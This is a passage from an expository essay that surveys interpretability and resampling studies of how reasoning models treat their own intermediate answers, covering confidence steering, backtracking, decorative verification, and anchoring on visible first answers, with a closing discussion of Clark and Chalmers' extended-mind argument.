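They also computed a "commitment direction" from the difference between last proposals and earlier ones. Steering with it changed the probability of backtracking words about as much as steering with the confidence direction did, but hardly affected the model's reported confidence. On the scale from 0 to 9, steering towards low confidence lowered the model's rating by 3.3 to 5.2 points, whereas steering against commitment lowered it by 0.3 to 0.6. The two directions were almost unrelated in the layers where the confidence direction had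 the most effect on backtracking.

The failed transfer makes sense if the commitment direction acts close to the choice of words. The researchers used the logit lens to see which words each direction promoted. One end of the commitment direction gave words like "However" and "But", and in Olmo the other end gave the first token of the marker that ends the reasoning. The ends of Olmo's confidence direction gave words like "questionable" and "flawless". If confidence helps determine whether the model backtracks, changing it should affect backtracking. Suppressing the word "but", however, need not make the model more confident.

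The direction controls how much a model rechecks far more than whether it changes its answer. In the continuations from wrong proposals, steering towards low confidence raised the share that ended correctly only from 16% or 17% to 18% or 19%. It also made the models abandon correct answers slightly more often.

### Confident words and confident states

Cheng and colleagues compared steering with editing the text. They edited mid-trace proposals that the model had followed with a backtracking word, either replacing each proposal with a confident sentence, such as "Therefore, my final answer is X", or adding that sentence after it. The control was the neutral sentence "So the answer is X".

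| Change at a mid-trace proposal | Change in the probability of a backtracking word (percentage points) | Change in the share of traces that end within 128 tokens (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing it with a confident sentence | −6 to +1 | +3 to +15 |
| Adding a neutral sentence | −11 to +6 | +6 to +24 |
| Adding a confident sentence | −31 to −3 | +16 to +44 |
| Steering towards high confidence at full strength | −71 to −48 | +11 to +26 |

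Steering suppressed backtracking words much more than any change to the text did, but adding a confident sentence was the most effective way to end the reasoning. Part of that effect comes from restating the answer, since adding a neutral sentence also had a considerable effect. A model that doesn't write "but" immediately may still start another check a sentence later.

The researchers also tried to prolong reasoning that was about to end. Replacing the last proposal with a hedged one, such as "Perhaps the answer is X", raised the probability of a backtracking word by about 30 percentage points in all three models. Adding a hedged sentence after the proposal worked less reliably, and steering the hidden states towards low confidence at full strength had more effect than either change in wording. Whether a model continues therefore depends on its hidden states as well as on how confident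 the text sounds.

### A credence or a stopping rule

The confidence direction might represent something like a credence in the current answer. It might also be part of a stopping rule, meaning whatever determines when the model ends its reasoning. These are easy to confuse, because a sensible reasoner stops when she is sure enough. In a simple version of such a rule, which is an illustration and not taken from any of these studies, the model stops when

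$$c > \tau$$

where c is its credence in the answer and τ is a threshold. Suppose that c is 0.7 and τ is 0.9, so the model keeps checking. Raising c to 0.95 would make it stop, but so would lowering τ to 0.6. Someone who saw only that the model had stopped writing "wait" couldn't tell which of the two had changed.

Reported confidence helps distinguish them. The confidence direction changes both the confidence rating and the backtracking, as a change in c would. The commitment direction changes the backtracking but barely changes the rating, which is more like a change in τ or a direct influence on the next word. On this evidence, the confidence direction is the better candidate for a credence.

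Even when nobody steers the model, its credence in an answer doesn't always predict whether it stops reasoning. Zhang and colleagues found that ending the Llama model's reasoning on MATH as soon as their probe gave an answer a probability of 0.9 saved 19% of the tokens without reducing accuracy. The model had kept reasoning although its hidden states already contained good evidence that the answer was correct. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models encode this information without using it efficiently. A model can also stop without being confident. Cheng and colleagues describe traces in which the model gives up, writing roughly that it has spent long enough and will go with its current answer. High confidence may therefore be enough to make a model stop, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

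Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that steering doesn't show how much a model relies on this direction without intervention, and their measurements without steering are mixed. In Olmo and Qwen, proposals closer to the confident end of the direction were more likely to be the last in their trace, with correlations of 0.49 and 0.64. In the model distilled from R1, the correlation was zero, although the direction still predicted whether the next word would be a backtracking word. Only Olmo and Qwen were trained with reinforcement learning, so the link between confidence and stopping may develop during that training, but three models are too few to tell.

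The direction might also represent an assured tone. A writer who sounds certain gives high ratings, avoids "but" and uses words like "flawless", so a model that was only imitating such a writer could produce all of these effects. To distinguish tone from confidence in the answer, researchers could steer the model towards high confidence just after it wrote 6 and check whether it became more likely to say that 360 has fewer than ten divisors. A change of tone alone shouldn't affect that answer.

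## Whether a written intermediate answer affects what follows

If a model is committed to the 6 in the divisor trace, the 6 should affect what the model does next. Ana's use of her answer in the next exercise was good evidence that she believed it. Researchers look for a similar effect in models by changing the text of a trace and observing whether the rest of the trace or the final answer changes. But an answer can also influence a model that isn't committed to it, because the model may be testing the answer or copying it.

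### Four changes to a trace

One option is forced answering, with the trace cut right after "6 divisors". If the model then answers "6", that may be only its best guess so far, or it may just be repeating the last number in the text.

Researchers can also replace the 6 with another number, such as 12, and let the model continue. If the model replies "12" or calculates with 12, the written number has influenced it. But the model never worked out the 12, so this shows how it treats a number inserted into its trace. It doesn't show whether the model was committed to the 6 it wrote itself.

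A third kind of test keeps the 6 and corrupts a later step, for example by overwriting a recheck with unrelated text. If the final answer stays the same, the model didn't need that step. The model may still have used the step when it was intact, since other steps often contain the same information and can make up for its loss.

In resampling, researchers go back to just before "so 6 divisors" and let the model write the rest many times. Suppose the model reaches the correct answer, 24, in 40 of 100 continuations where it writes the 6 and in 80 of 100 where it writes something else. In that case, writing the 6 made the correct answer less likely. Resampling has an advantage over planting text because the model writes every sentence itself. However, the result depends on what the model writes instead of the 6, and it doesn't show why the 6 mattered.

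### Stopping at an answer

To prepare training data for their fine-tuning experiments, Kang and colleagues cut reasoning traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B at points from the first to the sixth candidate answer and added the marker that ends the reasoning. The model that had written the trace then gave its final answer, which differed from the candidate answer at the cut in fewer than 0.5% of cases. They conclude that once a model settles on an answer, stopping it reliably produces that answer.

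The figure covers only traces that ended correctly and contained the correct answer more than six times. A trace that goes from 6 to 24 and stops would not have qualified, since it contains 24 only once. In the traces that did qualify, the model was unusually steady and was going to give the correct answer anyway, so we can learn little from the result about wrong answers that a model would have gone on to correct. Even for steady answers, the result doesn't distinguish commitment from copying, because a model that just copied the last number would do equally well.

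Kang and colleagues also tried stopping ordinary traces early, once a few plausible answers had appeared. Across five sets of mathematics problems, this saved 24.5% of the reasoning tokens and lowered accuracy by up to 2.9%. So stopping early usually did no harm, but some of the reasoning it removed had been useful.

### Corrupting a later step

Li and colleagues used the logit lens to estimate when a model had settled on an answer, and also tested whether the steps after that point affect its accuracy. They labelled steps "confabulated" where the reading for the correct answer had stopped changing. In 1,733 traces, they replaced one such step with text of the same length from a different trace, left everything else in place, and asked for a short answer. Accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, well within chance (p = 0.78), compared with 2.0 points when they replaced a neighbouring step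 and 2.1 when they replaced a random one.

They infer that the model actively ignores the text of these steps, but the average combines effects in opposite directions. The replacement lowered accuracy by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, a test of formal logic, and raised it by 9.7 points on a test of tracking shuffled objects. Accuracy would not have changed on either test if the model had ignored the steps. The test also replaced only one step at a time, so if a trace contains "24" in five places, overwriting one leaves the other four in place.

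In most of these traces, the model already gave the correct answer a probability close to 1, so the steps were probably not ones where the reading stayed low. The test is therefore modest evidence that once a model has a correct answer, it can often do without any particular later step. It provides no evidence about wrong intermediate answers, which the lens readings don't track.

Li and colleagues also cut 2,088 traces at a confabulated step. The models' accuracy was then 7.8 points higher than after a cut at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut at a neighbouring step. But the researchers had chosen the confabulated step with the highest reading for the correct answer, so the higher accuracy isn't surprising. The advantage over neighbouring steps also disappeared on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, where models have more to work out.

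### Which sentences change the outcome

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used resampling in *Thought Anchors* to find which sentences in a reasoning trace most affect the final answer. For each sentence, they compared the final answers of about 100 continuations in which the model wrote that sentence with those in which it wrote something with a different meaning. The most influential sentences tended to be those where the model planned or backtracked, rather than those where it calculated.

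One of their examples asks how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. Each hexadecimal digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first arrives at 20. It then suggests converting the number to decimal instead, which gives 19. The answers differ because 6 is 0110 in binary, and the number's leading zero doesn't count. Before the suggestion, the model would probably have answered 20, but the suggestion made 19 much more likely.

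This closely resembles a genuine revision, because the model found a reason against an answer it would probably have given and replaced it. But the turning point came before the model had found anything wrong, so it may have tried another method routinely, with the 20 still to be checked.

Cheng and colleagues used a simpler form of resampling when they had the model continue from wrong proposals. Most of the continuations ended in the same wrong answer, but the study didn't compare them with continuations in which the model had written something else at that point. We therefore can't tell how much writing the answer down made the model keep it, because the model might have been equally likely to end with that answer if it had not yet written it.

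Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, altered each reasoning step and scored it from 0 to 1 by how much it influenced the model's answer. They tested each step both with the surrounding reasoning intact and with that reasoning altered too. A step can therefore score high even if other steps normally supply the same information. The donor test could not detect the influence of such a step. For a Qwen-based model on AIME problems, an average of only 2.3% of steps scored 0.7 or more. The researchers call steps with little influence "decorative" and found that they include some passages in which the model appears to verify its own answer.

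The strong influence of backtracking in one study is compatible with the finding in the other that verification can be decorative. Backtracking that leads to a new method can change the outcome, as it did with the binary digits, while a recheck that arrives at the same number is unlikely to change it. A "wait" followed by a decorative recheck would be poor evidence that the model had reconsidered its answer.

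### Conclusions that no longer fit the evidence

Li, Shi and Li (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence*, studied what a model does when its trace supports one answer and the evidence in front of it supports another. They used questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, two tests that require combining facts from several passages. For each question, they edited the evidence to support a different answer, for instance by changing a person's birthplace. A model wrote a trace from one version of the evidence and then answered with the other version in view.

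They asked for the answer in two ways. In "continuation", they put the trace after the evidence as the model's own reasoning, closed the reasoning, and had the model answer immediately. In a separate request, they put the same trace in the user's message, followed by the evidence. The table shows how often each of three models gave the outdated conclusion from the trace. Each pair of evidence versions produced two answers, so the 69.4% for GPT-OSS 20B is a share of 1,066 answers.

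| Model | Test | Pairs | Outdated answer in continuation | Outdated answer in a separate request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | HotpotQA | 533 | 69.4% | 15.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | MuSiQue | 293 | 82.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | HotpotQA | 459 | 77.6% | 19.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | MuSiQue | 310 | 75.8% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | HotpotQA | 638 | 72.2% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | MuSiQue | 364 | 79.8% | 52.3% |

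Across all six models tested in continuation, the share of outdated answers ranged from 65.6% of 1,122 to 87.0% of 562. Telling Qwen3-14B to check its reasoning against the evidence made no real difference on HotpotQA; it still gave the outdated answer 73.6% of the time. But the researchers had already closed its reasoning, so it had no room to write out a check. When they let it reason again and presented the old trace as notes that might be wrong, it gave the outdated answer in 4.4% of cases and followed the evidence in 86.6%.

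This last result is the closer comparison to a model that writes "wait" after an intermediate answer, because that model can also reason again. A written conclusion seems to influence a model strongly when it must reply at once, and much less when it has been warned and can work through the problem again.

Li, Shi and Li also tested which part of a trace supplies the answer, using 2,000 questions from each test. Qwen3-4B got 48.0% of the HotpotQA questions right with its whole trace, 46.0% with only the last line, 42.1% with everything except the last line, and 41.8% with no trace. Removing the last line eliminated nearly all the benefit of the trace. The claim that answers come mainly from the last line fits Qwen3-14B less well. Its scores under the same four conditions were 53.1%, 52.2%, 50.2% and 43.7%, so the earlier lines alone preserved about two thirds of the benefit, perhaps because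 they often contained the answer too.

Another experiment replaced the correct answer in a trace with the title of an irrelevant passage and left all the evidence available. It covered four Qwen3 models and used questions that each model had originally got right, 961 to 1,064 per model on HotpotQA and 590 to 713 on MuSiQue. Between 39.9% and 63.6% of the previously correct answers became wrong. The models gave the inserted title as their answer in 27.5% to 41.8% of the swapped cases. The swap was possible only where the trace contained the correct answer, and the paper doesn't report how many cases that left.

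For comparison, deleting the step most similar to the supporting evidence made only 5.4% to 16.3% of correct answers wrong. The written conclusion had much more effect than a step towards it. However, these traces were short (averaging 68 tokens for Qwen3-14B in the conflict experiment), and the models had finished reasoning. An answer halfway through a trace of several thousand tokens may have less influence.

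### Showing a model its own first answer

An experimenter can delete a language model's first answer from the text and see how the model answers without it. This is hard to do with people, who usually remember an answer they have just given. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) used deletion to isolate the effect of a first answer.

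They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city, then asked again and let it change its answer. The conversation either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". The model also received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was blank. Gemma answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 combinations of these conditions.

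On average, Gemma's second answer differed from its first 32.5% of the time when the first was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, Gemma never changed its answer. Showing the first answer also raised Gemma's confidence in that option by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, though it added no new information about the city.

When the advice disagreed with Gemma's first answer, Gemma switched 39.2% of the time if that answer was visible and 85.0% of the time if it was hidden. With the answer visible, it switched more often when the adviser's stated accuracy was higher. When the first answer is hidden, the model is answering afresh, so a different second answer isn't a change of mind. The comparison measures how much seeing a written answer makes the model more likely to keep it.

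Kumaran and colleagues compared these shifts with those of an ideal reasoner. Suppose Gemma has a credence of 0.8 in option b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time recommends a. Its credence in b should become

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} \approx 0.63$$

so it should keep its answer. With the first answer hidden, Gemma's confidence fell on average about 2.6 times as far as it should have after contrary advice. In this example, such a fall would take it to about 0.37, and it would switch. Adding the 0.21 from seeing its own answer would bring it back to 0.58. Gemma's firmness therefore came partly from an unjustified boost, which happened to offset an overreaction to criticism.

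GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible to them. The abstract attributes increased confidence to all three models, but the researchers could not measure confidence in o1-preview because they had no access to its token probabilities. This matters here because o1-preview is the only one of the three that writes a long reasoning trace before it replies.

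Further experiments tested why Gemma stuck to its answers. If it had only been copying, it should also have stuck to an obviously wrong answer. The researchers asked which of two numbers was even, a question Gemma always got right, and put the wrong choice in its earlier reply. Gemma abandoned the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers. When the researchers returned to the latitude questions and told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model, seeing the answer no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

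Li, Shi and Li did not find that ownership had this effect. When a separate request labelled the trace as the model's own earlier reasoning, their three models followed the evidence slightly more often, by 3.2 to 7.7 points. The order of the text had a much larger effect on Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B, which followed the evidence 27.2 to 36.6 points less often when the trace came after it instead of before it. Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Gemma 3 had only its memory to check its first answer against, whereas these models were given the relevant passages.

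### A claim, a hypothesis or copied text

These experiments show that a written answer can affect what follows. A model may treat the answer as settled and use it in further work. It may treat the answer as a hypothesis, which determines what it checks next. Or it may copy the answer because it is in the text, whatever the reasons for or against it.

The inserted titles are the best evidence of copying. The models often gave these titles as answers, even though they had not derived them and had the full evidence available. The influence of word order also suggests that part of the effect comes from whatever the model read last. But copying can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma rejected most planted answers to the even-number question, and the source of a visible answer affected whether Gemma kept it.

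In the example about binary digits, the 20 acted more like a hypothesis. The model kept comparing it with another method, and its disagreement with 19 needed explaining. Dang and colleagues found that checking lasts longer when an answer conflicts with the model's first guess, which also fits an answer acting as a hypothesis. Qwen3-14B rejected its outdated notes, but this is weaker evidence because the prompt told it to recheck them.

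Reliance on an intermediate answer as a claim has the least evidence. Most of the experiments measured whether the same answer reappeared, which would happen whether it was a claim, a well-supported hypothesis or a copied number. *Thought Anchors* comes closer to the right test. In a further experiment, it blocked the model's attention to one sentence and measured the effect on each later sentence. This can show that a later step depends on an intermediate answer, but not whether that step builds on the answer or checks it.

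A stronger test would combine replacement with Ana's next exercise. Researchers could copy a run just after the 6, replace the 6 with 12 in some of the copies, and ask the probability question in every copy. If the model answers 6 in 360 in the unaltered copies and 12 in 360 in the altered ones, it uses the written number as a premise. If it recalculates the number of divisors each time, it was not treating that number as settled. A yes-or-no question, such as whether 360 has more than ten divisors, would help rule out mere copying.

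### Whether a written commitment can be the model's own

Gemma changed its answers much more often once the text no longer showed them. Even if the commitment was held in the text, it may still have been the model's, since people also keep commitments in writing. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to know. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers argue that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked, because the notebook does for him what memory does for other people.

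Clark and Chalmers count the entry in Otto's notebook as part of his mind because he always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what he finds there. They suggest, more tentatively, that he must also have endorsed the entry in the past and that it must be there because he did. An intermediate answer resembles such an entry in most of these respects. It remains available to the model at every later token, and the continuation results suggest that a model often uses it without checking it. If the run is what has beliefs, the intermediate answer is already part of the thing that has them, because the run includes its text.

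The requirement of past endorsement is harder to apply. An answer researchers insert doesn't meet it, any more than a forged entry in Otto's notebook would. Even an answer the model wrote may not meet it if the software happened to pick "6" when the model gave another answer nearly the same probability. Whether an answer meets the requirement can't affect what the model does next, because identical text produces identical hidden states whether the model or a researcher wrote the 6.

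Experiments on what follows an answer therefore can't show that the answer is the model's own in this historical sense, but they can show whether the model treats it as a conclusion supported by reasons. Researchers could plant 12 after working that leads to 12 in one trace, and after working that leads to 6 in another. If the model accepts the 12 only where the working supports it, it is evaluating the answer, whereas if it accepts the 12 equally in both traces, it will continue from whatever number is written there.
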